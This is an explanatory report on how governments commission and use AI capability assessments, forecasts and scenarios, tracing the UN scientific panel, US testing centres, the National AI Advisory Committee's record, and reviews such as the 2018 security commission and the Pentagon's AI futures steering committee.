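# How governments assess and forecast AI capabilities, and how the findings revise national plans

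## What governments ask for when they commission an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do at some future time, or of when they will gain a particular capability. Governments want forecasts because a law or research programme can take years to prepare, and AI systems change a good deal in that time. They commission these forecasts from advisory committees, testing institutes and panels of scientists.

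Governments seldom ask experts for a forecast alone. In October 2026 the US government created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group could meet that request with test results, dated predictions or descriptions of imagined futures. A plan based on one of these products can go wrong if readers mistake that product for another.

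### Assessments, forecasts and scenarios

Finding software flaws that an intruder can exploit is a convenient example because attackers and defenders both use this skill.

An official who wants to know how well current AI systems find flaws in software needs a capability assessment. Testers give a model the code of programs whose flaws they already know, then count the flaws it finds, the flaws it misses and the false alarms. The result applies to one model on one date under stated conditions, for instance with the developer's safeguards switched off. Another team can repeat the test, but the next model may make the result obsolete.

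An official who wants to know what systems will probably do by some date needs a forecast. A usable one might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, a freely downloadable model will match the best score of October 2026 on a named flaw-finding test (the numbers are invented). This forecast has a date, a probability and a way to tell who was right. A single outcome cannot show whether 60% was a good estimate, however. Judging that requires a long record from the same forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, words its questions in this style. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) lists one on whether Google or DeepMind would release a public interface for a large language model before 1 April 2023.

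A planner may also ask for scenarios, which describe events that could happen and that the plan should be able to handle. For example, criminals might obtain a strong flaw-finding model a year before the people who maintain hospital and power-grid software can repair the flaws it finds. The planner would then need to know who patches what first and whether the current budget covers the work. A scenario isn't a claim about the most likely course of events, so nobody can score it afterwards. Even an unlikely scenario may be a good reason to change a plan. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told UN News in *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that he would like more governments to understand the scenarios for AI's development.

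Public accounts of expert findings often mix assessments, forecasts and scenarios. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, a wire summary of the UN panel's first report in July 2026, puts all three in a single list of warnings. The list includes an assessment that criminals already use AI to assist cyberattacks, and a forecast that AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, though the summary gives no date or probability for it. It also includes a warning that advanced abilities may let novices commit fraud or spread disinformation, a possibility of the sort that scenarios explore. A minister who does not distinguish between these kinds of claims could regulate things that do not exist yet or miss attacks that are under way.

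Three terms come up at every stage. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another or with its successor; ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, has served this purpose in image recognition. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a rule for frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but authors differ over which tasks count and which people set the standard. Two forecasters who give different years for AGI may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in their definitions.

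An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use the word for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order, for now, applies it to the same technologies that the statutory definition of AI already covers. Agencies that use the phrase in documents from late 2026 are therefore not making a claim about capability.

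### From mandate to revised plan

The process has five steps. A law, resolution or order gives a body a mandate that sets a subject and usually a deadline. The body gathers evidence. Experts then judge what the evidence means. Test results can't replace this judgment, because tests rarely match the question a government has. The experts make recommendations, and the government decides whether to revise its plan.

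The UN panel shows how long the early steps take and how later ones can be left out. The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, ten months after it received its mandate and less than a week before governments met in Geneva to discuss the report. Its next annual report is to inform a meeting in May 2027. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) call for a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot make recommendations and each government has to work out for itself what its plan should now contain.

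The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that policymakers need science to govern AI well, but that firm findings may arrive too late to use. This is the best argument for asking for forecasts and scenarios as well as assessments. It also means that a government will often have to revise a plan based on evidence that its own scientists call incomplete.

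### The bodies that do the work

A standing committee is a lasting group of advisers with a fixed remit. US law provides for one on AI. The president also has a general Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and in 2026 Trump commissioned a report on AI risks from it. A standing committee can return to a question and compare its new answer with its earlier one. It can only advise, and it depends on the government of the day to appoint its members and read its reports.

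A temporary commission has a deadline and then disbands. The Super Intelligence Force, which consists largely of serving officials, closely resembles one. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that at its first meeting the group set up three committees and assigned a risk study to David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser. Its 120 days run out in February 2027, unless the administration extends the work or hands it to someone else. Serving officials can act on a finding through their own agencies faster than outside advisers can. But a group that disbands after four months will not be around to check whether its forecasts came true, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

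Testing institutes produce their own evidence. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An advisory committee working from published papers has no comparable evidence. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has no direct regulatory powers, although it appears to have more influence inside its government.

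Funding and publication matter too. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget; Transformer puts the ratio closer to one-sixth. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre, since renamed CAISSI, from publishing its model assessments. Officials can still receive its findings privately, but outside experts can no longer check them.

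An international panel can give many governments a common starting point, including those with no testing institute. The UN panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates for three-year terms. At its first meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel was scientific, whereas an earlier UN advisory body on AI had been policy-oriented (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel has to balance governments' demand for assessments that take account of political realities against scientists' need to be free from political influence to be credible. The United States will not cede authority over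 AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence, its representative said, and the representative also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported.

### Whittlestone and Clark's case for monitoring

All these bodies rely on information that someone has to collect. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments collect it themselves, continuously. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark was at Anthropic, an AI developer, and so worked in the industry that the monitoring would cover.

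Whittlestone and Clark noted that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased language systems had all reached the public before governments had the means to examine them. Ministries use inflation figures to set economic policy and traffic data to plan roads, but on AI they mostly convened experts as problems came up, which Whittlestone and Clark judged too ad hoc and too slow. They accepted that an ad hoc group is sometimes the best choice, when very little is known or changes have come in quick succession. But they argued that without continuous data, a government will often not know when to convene one.

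The proposal separates measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time. If AI tools for attacking software were developing much faster than tools for defending it, for example, repeated measurements would reveal a trend that a one-off study could easily miss. The government could then revise its plans to put more money into cyberdefence research.

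They wanted governments to measure systems already in use, research in progress, and the maturity of AI in fields that matter to policy, such as medical diagnosis or security. Their model for measuring deployed systems was earlier work on computer vision. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial computer vision products performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The US standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and some 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. For research, they proposed counting papers, following benchmark scores, and tracking inputs such as computing power and dataset size.

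They expected this to help governments check compliance with regulation, rank products so that companies compete on fairness, compare national strengths, receive early warnings and direct research funding. The last of these bears most directly on national research plans. Extra money may be useful in a field that advances quickly on benchmarks but attracts few researchers. If a field produces many papers but little progress, it may need targeted support to overcome an obstacle.

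The proposal gives forecasting little emphasis. It lists, among other questions, how effective a system is at a task and which applications might be possible in two to five years. The proposal's case for answering the second question is that the technologies affecting society in 2021 had spent well over a decade in research, and that "scaling laws" link the resources used to train a model to its performance. This is a fair argument that governments need not be surprised by the direction of progress, but a weaker one that they can predict dates. An agency that had counted papers on face recognition would have foreseen the products, but not the year in which a company would sell one.

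Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not adopt the scheme, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, surprised legislators would write hurried laws, and private interests would fund their own measurement schemes. The situation in 2026 partly resembles these predictions. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now promote outside evaluation firms, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access and end their services.

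In a more instructive case, the government did have the information. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and its director was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen the general problem of a measurement body that is poorly connected to the right parts of government. They proposed starting with small pilots, each answering a need that a named part of government already had. That may work for routine policy, but it is harder to see how it would have helped here, where the officials cared a great deal about the subject and could easily get the test results.

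### What a government is well placed to see

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, took up the proposal in July 2023 with support from a UK government research programme. It reviewed existing efforts to monitor AI and found gaps that outsiders could not close. Annual surveys such as Stanford University's AI Index go out of date between editions. Epoch, a research group that tracks the computing power behind large models, depends on what developers choose to publish, and OpenAI had just withheld the size, training computation and dataset details of GPT-4. The AI Incident Database relies on news stories and user reports, which cover spectacular failures more than small, common ones.

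A government can do better than these groups because it can require companies to disclose the same facts in the same format, receive commercial secrets in confidence, and share findings with other governments. The institute went further here than Whittlestone and Clark, who had said that officials should see only what an ordinary customer could see. The difference matters most for frontier models, since a developer may hold its most capable system back from customers for months. Governments have since moved towards the institute's view. CAISI, for example, works on unreleased models, though in the United States this access depends on agreements with the companies.

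The institute was wary of using benchmarks as a basis for policy. A model can score well because its training data included the test questions. A score also does not show how the developer achieved it, and most benchmarks do not measure effects on people. A government that used scores alone to decide which research to fund could pay for unreliable tools.

Nor did the institute want central government to collect everything. Medical regulators, for instance, already know the makers of diagnostic devices and can interpret what an AI tool does in a clinic. The arrangement comes under strain with foundation models, general-purpose systems on which developers build hundreds of separate products, because a dozen regulators might then question the same company about the same model. The institute therefore suggested a central function to deal with the developers directly. It also proposed pilots that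 could start at once:

- a national record of harms and failures from AI systems;
- regular statistics on the use of computing power and expected demand for it;
- advance notice to the government of large training runs.

The case for following computing power was that it is easier to track than data or talent and was, in 2023, a promising indicator of risky capabilities. The institute warned that more efficient training could make it a less reliable indicator. It also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much advance notice a government would need to prepare, or what it would do with the time.

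### Which of the proposals now exist

The American and British governments test AI models before release. American testing remains voluntary, under a scheme for frontier models that the president ordered in June 2026, and in September six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes. An American system for reporting incidents is at an earlier stage. The Super Intelligence Force is to develop protocols for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks and, according to press reports of its charter, to consider whether the law should require such warnings.

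Continuous monitoring of AI systems after release has progressed less. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) were still arguing that governments should help connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and effects. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish safety on their own (reported in UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*). In May 2026, the institute asked British policymakers for shared metrics and for ongoing monitoring instead of one-off compliance exercises (reported in Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, 2026).

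## The standing committee in US law and its record

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became US law on 1 January 2021. It created the National AI Initiative, a programme that coordinates federal work on AI research, trustworthy AI and workforce training. It also set a procedure for updating the national research plan. Under the act, officials write the plan, outside experts advise on how well it works and on the state of the technology, and the officials consider that advice when they revise the plan.

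### How the Act links advice to the plan

The officials sit on an interagency committee co-chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, in annual rotation, someone from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation. The U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, section 9413 of Title 15, gave the committee two years to write a strategic plan with goals, priorities and metrics. The plan must cover, among other things, which research areas need federal money, how agencies will support long-term work, and how they will provide data and computing facilities. Each year the committee also proposes a joint budget meant to fit those goals.

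The experts form the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, section 9414, lists thirteen subjects on which NAIAC advises the president and the office that runs the Initiative. Four of these matter most for revising the plan. NAIAC is to advise on:

- how far the Initiative has met its goals, by the interagency committee's own metrics;
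- the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence";
- the need to update the Initiative;
- whether the strategic plan is helping the United States to keep its lead.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report findings and recommendations to the president and ten committees of Congress | NAIAC | 1 January 2022, then at least every three years |
| Write the strategic plan | Interagency committee | 1 January 2023, with updates at least every three years |
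| Consider NAIAC's recommendations | Interagency committee | None |

The order of the deadlines made sense. NAIAC's first report would have arrived a year before the plan was due, and if both bodies kept to their three-year cycles, the officials would always have had a fairly recent report to work from.

Section 9414 is much less specific about what NAIAC must report than about when. It mentions AGI once and does not define it, so a finding on "progress" means little until the committee chooses a definition. It also prescribes no method and does not require test results, dates or probabilities, so a paragraph of opinion would satisfy it. This freedom has some merit, because a definition or test that Congress fixed in 2020 might have become outdated within a few years. But it leaves the committee with the hardest part of the work, which is choosing the definition and the method.

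The Act requires the interagency committee to "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of universities, states, industry and others. It does not require anyone to publish a response or explain why a proposal was rejected. NAIAC's reports also go to Congress, so a congressional committee could demand an explanation, but it does not have to.

### The milestone proposal of 2016

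The idea that the government should follow AI progress predates the Act. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Obama White House in October 2016, recommended that a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. The subcommittee was to revise its list of milestones as knowledge advanced and expert opinion changed, and to consider reporting to the public as well. The report also asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and asked companies to keep the government informed of milestones they were likely to reach soon.

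A milestone is an achievement, described beforehand, that would indicate a significant advance. For instance, officials could watch for the first system to repair a large, unfamiliar program without human help. They can check whether this has happened, but to check "progress toward AGI" in the same way, somebody must first choose the steps. A developer may reach a milestone with a system that can do little else, which would make the advance seem broader than it was. The 2016 report's provision for revising the list of milestones would have helped with this, but only after the first false signal.

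Neither section of the Act cites the 2016 report, so it would be too much to say that the report led to them. The two share an aim, but the Act provides fewer means of achieving it. The 2016 proposal relied on serving officials with regular access to senior leaders. The Act assigns the question about AGI to unpaid outsiders who may report as seldom as every three years, and it gives them no list of milestones. It also omits any request that companies tell the committee what they are about to achieve.

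### A first report sixteen months late

According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, the department announced the first appointments to NAIAC on 14 April 2022, three and a half months after the committee's first report was due. The members met in May 2022 and published the report in May 2023, sixteen months late.

NAIAC's first report was due before the interagency committee's plan, but because of the delay it came out four months after the plan's deadline of 1 January 2023. The officials therefore could not wait for the report and still finish on time.

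NAIAC worked faster after that. By its own account, it spent its first year learning how the government used and oversaw AI, then began holding public sessions nearly every month and publishing short papers between its annual reports. *National AI Advisory Committee*, its web page, lists eighteen meetings between May 2022 and May 2024, including some held by its subcommittee on law enforcement. The Act required only one report every three years, so after its late start NAIAC published more often than it had to.

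### What NAIAC wrote about the pace of progress

NAIAC came closest to the milestone idea in its first report. According to MeriTalk, it recommended an AI Research and Innovation Observatory, perhaps within the NSF, to identify and measure "key indicators of technical progress in AI". The observatory would also analyse the effects and costs of AI and report its findings to officials, so that policy and technology could develop together. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed a similar monitoring scheme two years earlier. Clark was a member of NAIAC, but it is unclear from the published accounts who suggested the observatory.

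When Congress asked NAIAC about AI progress, the committee recommended that the government set up a different body to measure it. This was reasonable, given NAIAC's limited resources. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) puts the committee's operating costs at about $750,000 a year, with the equivalent of two full-time staff. Its members are volunteers with other jobs, who could read test results and question developers but had no means of testing models themselves. Still, the recommendation left Congress's question unanswered, and NAIAC could have given a provisional answer from published evidence while it waited for the new body.

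In October 2023 NAIAC issued two papers closer to the subject, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* and *On AI and Existential Risk*. It also had a working group on AI futures, whose six members included Clark and executives from Microsoft and Amazon. But NAIAC issued the first paper as findings and the second as a statement, and lists both as "non-decisional documents", separate from its recommendations. The eighteen items in the main list of recommendations deal mostly with present-day matters such as procurement, AI literacy, careers and police use of AI. In one, NAIAC calls for better monitoring of emerging risks through reports of adverse events, which would show harm that systems had already done. A January 2025 copy of the page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), adds a paper on field testing.

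NAIAC's annual report, the *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), has even less detail on this point. Its introduction devotes several paragraphs to new policies, from Biden's executive order to Singapore's national strategy, and one short paragraph to the technology. That paragraph says foundation models "continue to expand in their power and capabilities", but not how much they had expanded in the past year or whether the pace was rising or falling.

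The last document, a draft report for President Trump from January 2025, is the most telling because NAIAC wrote it to help a new administration set priorities. It covers ten areas, including education, health, small business and law enforcement. The term "artificial general intelligence" appears only in the appendix, where NAIAC reprints its legal mandate. The draft doesn't assess how fast AI is advancing, although some of its advice depends on that pace. For example, it recommends training and public assistance for workers whom AI displaces. An official planning such a programme would want to know whether to expect the displacement within two years or over twenty, and roughly how many people it would affect.

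The draft does recommend more money for the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and research on how to evaluate AI agents and robots. NAIAC evidently thought capability assessment was important but that another body should do it. This may have been the right division of labour, but the committee still had to use that body's results to judge the research plan, and the draft does not do so.

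It is hard to tell from NAIAC's publications why it wrote so little about AGI. The Act mentioned the subject in one phrase in a list of thirteen duties and did not give it priority. Many of the other duties had obvious supporters on the committee or concerned problems that agencies faced that year. AGI also divided experts, and a committee that works by consensus may prefer topics on which its members can agree.

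### What the government did with the advice

In its 2024 report, NAIAC argued that the government had acted on its advice, matching its recommendations from the previous year with actions by the Biden administration, mostly in the executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Some of the matches are close. For example, NAIAC had wanted chief AI officers in federal agencies, and the order required each agency to designate one. Others are looser, such as the match for a proposal that included, among other measures, a degree-granting academy to train technologists for public service. The corresponding passage of the order directs officials to identify where the government most needs AI talent.

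Even a close match does not show that NAIAC's advice caused the action. The report lists a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, as a response to NAIAC, but the order itself refers to the recommendations of a separate task force that had designed the resource. A White House that already favoured chief AI officers and shared computing might have done the same without NAIAC. The list suggests that the committee's advice was in line with the administration's thinking, and perhaps strengthened it.

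This advice also reached agencies through an executive order, which a later president can revoke, rather than by the route in the Act. Trump revoked the Biden-era policy in his first week in office, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Some of what NAIAC had supported outlasted the order. The NSF, for instance, continued the computing pilot and announced an operations centre for it after July 2025.

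Under the Act, NAIAC is supposed to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office in the White House. But the office had no permanent director for at least part of the committee's active life. In its first report, in 2023, NAIAC asked the White House to fill that post and other vacancies. In January 2025 it again asked for a fully staffed and funded office.

### Signs of life since January 2025

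On 28 January 2025 NAIAC voted for its draft report to the new administration, according to *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin. The draft's footnotes tie its proposals to Trump's first-term orders, and the members offered to meet his officials and begin "a sustained dialogue". The draft wrongly states that Trump signed the Act in December 2019, more than a year before it became law. The vote appears to be NAIAC's last act on the public record.

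Most of the members' terms ended soon afterwards. The committee's web page lists 25 people, two of whom left in early 2024, while the other 23 had terms ending in April 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed four more in September 2024. Their terms are three years each, according to ExecutiveGov (2024), so they should run until September 2027. Unless the department has since appointed others or renewed some of the old terms, NAIAC has at most four members, fewer than the minimum of nine its charter requires.

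NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, states that no meetings are scheduled. NIST invites nominations there and says that members may have to advise on topics from the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It publishes no list of members but gives an email address for requesting one. The committee still exists in law and has an administrator, but there is no public evidence that anyone is doing its work.

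Whether NAIAC has broken its duty to report depends on which document counts as its last report. If only the first report counts, the next was due by May 2026. If the 2024 report also counts, the next is due by May 2027. If NAIAC finished the January 2025 draft and sent it to the president and Congress, the deadline moves to early 2028. A committee that has to report only every three years can be inactive for most of that time without missing a deadline.

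Meanwhile the government began to revise the research plan through public comment. In April 2025, the month most NAIAC terms ended, the NSF asked the public for ideas for a new strategic plan. Public comments can bring in people no committee would have thought of. But respondents write separately, usually have an interest to defend, and don't have the task of weighing the evidence on capabilities and agreeing on a finding.

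### How a statutory committee falls idle

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most federal committees of outside advisers. It applies to more than a thousand groups, which generally must announce their meetings and open them to the public. Under section 14, a committee normally ends after two years unless the government renews it. Presidents renew some committees in batches. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), for example, renewed the Religious Liberty Commission and committees for several national monuments.

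A president can abolish a committee that no law requires, including one that he or an earlier president created by order. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order* explains that he cannot abolish one that a statute requires. The 2020 Act requires NAIAC, so only Congress can repeal that requirement. The Act also exempts the committee from the two-year limit.

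These rules keep NAIAC in existence but do not ensure that it does any work. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the members, who serve at his discretion. A NIST employee, the designated federal officer, must call or approve every meeting and approve its agenda, and may adjourn a meeting if the officer judges that to be in the public interest. The committee cannot act without a quorum of about half its eligible members. The charter provides for at least two meetings a year, but these also depend on the officer to call them. The members cannot convene themselves if the officer calls no meetings, and section 9414 sets no deadline for the Secretary to fill vacancies.

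The department filed the committee's charter on 13 September 2024, and it expires after four years unless renewed or ended earlier. By September 2028, the department will have to decide at least whether to file another. Before then, pressure would have to come from Congress, which can call the Secretary to a hearing, attach conditions to his budget or rewrite the Act.

### The wider cuts

NAIAC went quiet while the administration was closing many other advisory committees. On 19 February 2025 Trump signed an order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. It abolished several named committees and required officials to identify others that were unnecessary. Six days later the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, used the order to end one of its own advisory committees, which had begun to study the responsible use of AI in government only a few months before.

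The Fulcrum describes the purchasing agency's committee as established by law, which, under the rules as the article explains them, should have prevented its closure. But the article cites only the general 1972 Act, which governs how committees operate and does not by itself require an agency to have a particular one. The case is therefore weak evidence that the administration will close committees that Congress has mandated.

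Estimates of the wider cuts vary with what people count. The journal *Nature* found that the administration had ended more than 100 science-focused committees. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 at science agencies in 2025. Public Citizen, another advocacy group, found that by March 2026 more than a quarter of the committees on health care had closed. NPR's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, carried by Michigan Public, gives all three figures.

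The government argues that it should save money and remove bodies that achieve little. The letter to members of the purchasing committee cited the president's aim of a smaller government with less waste, fraud and abuse. The White House told NPR that the closed committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but gave no reasons for particular closures. NASA called the end of its astrophysics committee a restructuring and said it had merged several committees into one.

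Some committees no doubt deserve that description, and advisers have an obvious interest in defending their own. But outsiders can't tell which committees deserve it unless the government gives reasons for each closure. A federal committee on long COVID closed before its first meeting, so officials can hardly have judged it by its results. Nicole Darnall, a former member of the purchasing committee, was surprised by its closure because it was working on government efficiency, the administration's stated goal.

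Other former members defend the committees with examples of their work. Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, recalled that one of his committees advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly agreed, and Meza thinks the members were able to say no because they were independent. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who sat on NASA's astrophysics committee, said that the agency sometimes ignored its advice, but that it was still important to have the advice on record. Similarly, even if the interagency committee ignored every NAIAC recommendation, a public report on AI progress would let Congress compare the experts' findings with the plan's assumptions.

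None of the government's statements about the cuts mentions NAIAC. Critics could fairly call the committee ineffective because its reports barely discuss AGI. That would be a reason to give it a clearer question and some resources, since leaving it idle has produced no assessment either.

The administration still takes advice on AI from outside government. In March 2026 it named technology executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the separate White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October.

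Companies were also well represented on NAIAC, with twelve of its first 27 members. But the Act requires that academic institutions, nonprofit groups and federal laboratories be represented too, and the first members included several professors and a trade-union technologist. The council may well advise the president on AI capabilities, perhaps with better access to him than NAIAC had. However, the Act assigns the review of the research plan to NAIAC, and a different body can omit that review.

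### The attempt to renew the Act

In 2026 Congress began work on renewing and revising the Act. On 14 January a subcommittee of the House Science Committee questioned OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, partly to prepare for this. The committee's background paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), summarises what the Act asked of OSTP, the NSF and NIST, but the summary does not mention NAIAC. The paper notes that the administration's AI Action Plan calls for an updated research plan and that the NSF had asked for public comments nine months earlier, but it does not mention a finished plan.

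Several bills followed. One by Representative Ted Lieu, published in April, would amend the 2020 Act and add programmes for AI research and education (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026).

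Their draft revives the 2016 idea. It would make CAISI permanent and have it evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, more than a hundred times NAIAC's operating budget. The centre could supply the evidence that NAIAC lacked. Someone would still have to decide what that evidence meant for the research plan, and measuring progress does not by itself oblige anyone to revise it.

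The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into eleven bills. One of them would write the testing centre into the 2020 Act (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9363 (119th)*). The House Science Committee approved that bill 29–0 in June, but members put off changes to the centre's funding (Roll Call, 2026).

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills had cleared the House committee by 17 September and none had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", said the sponsors could combine the bills into one for a floor vote in December. The Senate would then have to pass it before the president could sign it. Until Congress changes the Act, the interagency committee must update its plan at least every three years, and NAIAC must advise on whether the plan is working.

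## Reviews with a single deadline

A temporary body has one broad question to answer by a single deadline. It cannot leave a difficult subject for a later report, as NAIAC could with any of its thirteen. Since 2018, the US government has set up at least three such bodies for AI: a commission made up mostly of outsiders, a committee of Pentagon leaders, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

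### The commission of 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. This annual act sets policy for the armed forces, and members attach other projects to it because Congress nearly always passes it. The commission had to work out how the United States should advance AI for its security and defence. Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Other commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

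The commission had resources that NAIAC would later lack, including its own full-time staff and access to classified briefings. It was reluctant to give the public access to its work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued it, and a federal judge ruled that it had to answer requests for records and open its meetings. Congress had planned for the commission to end in October 2020 but extended it by a year.

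The commission published its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021. It warned that the country was not ready to defend itself or compete in an era of AI, and it urged the government to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress never adopted that schedule, but it wrote several of the commission's other proposals into law. Some became law before the final report was finished, because the commission had been sending Congress recommendations in batches since early 2020.

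How many of the commission's recommendations Congress enacted depends on whether partial adoption counts. For example, the commission recommended a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence. In the act for fiscal 2021, Congress allowed the Pentagon to form such a committee but did not require it to, and left out the intelligence official.

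The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, where much of the staff continued the work. After paying for three years of expertise, the government no longer had a body to check whether the report's predictions had come true.

### What section 1535 asks of the Pentagon

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, US Congress gave the next attempt to insiders. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two of the three people the commission had wanted to lead the steering committee it proposed.

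The other members include the second-in-command of each military service, the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary may add representatives from other parts of the department and from "innovation centers", which could bring in a few people from companies or universities. The law reserves no seat for an independent scientist or a civilian agency.

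The first of the committee's six duties is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI.

Its second duty is to forecast. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several periods into the future. The law names these technologies:

- current and emerging models, including frontier models and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change;
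- agentic algorithms, which let software carry out a task in many steps on its own;
- neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells;
- uses of cognitive science in designing AI;
- the infrastructure needed to deploy new systems at scale;
- new designs for chips.

The committee can add to this list and probably should, because the item on infrastructure covers the deployment of AI systems but does not mention the computing power developers use to train them. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute had singled out computing power as easier to track than data or talent. The law also doesn't specify the form of the forecast, so the committee could comply by giving dated probabilities or by simply describing progress as rapid and uncertain.

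Two of the duties concern adversaries. The committee must assess how adversaries' technology, operations and military doctrine may develop, including any pursuit of AGI. It must then analyse the threats from adversaries' use of AI and propose ways to counter those threats. The text names no country, but in *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) take China to be the main concern. Outsiders will find this part the hardest to check, since the best evidence about a rival's military AI is likely to be secret.

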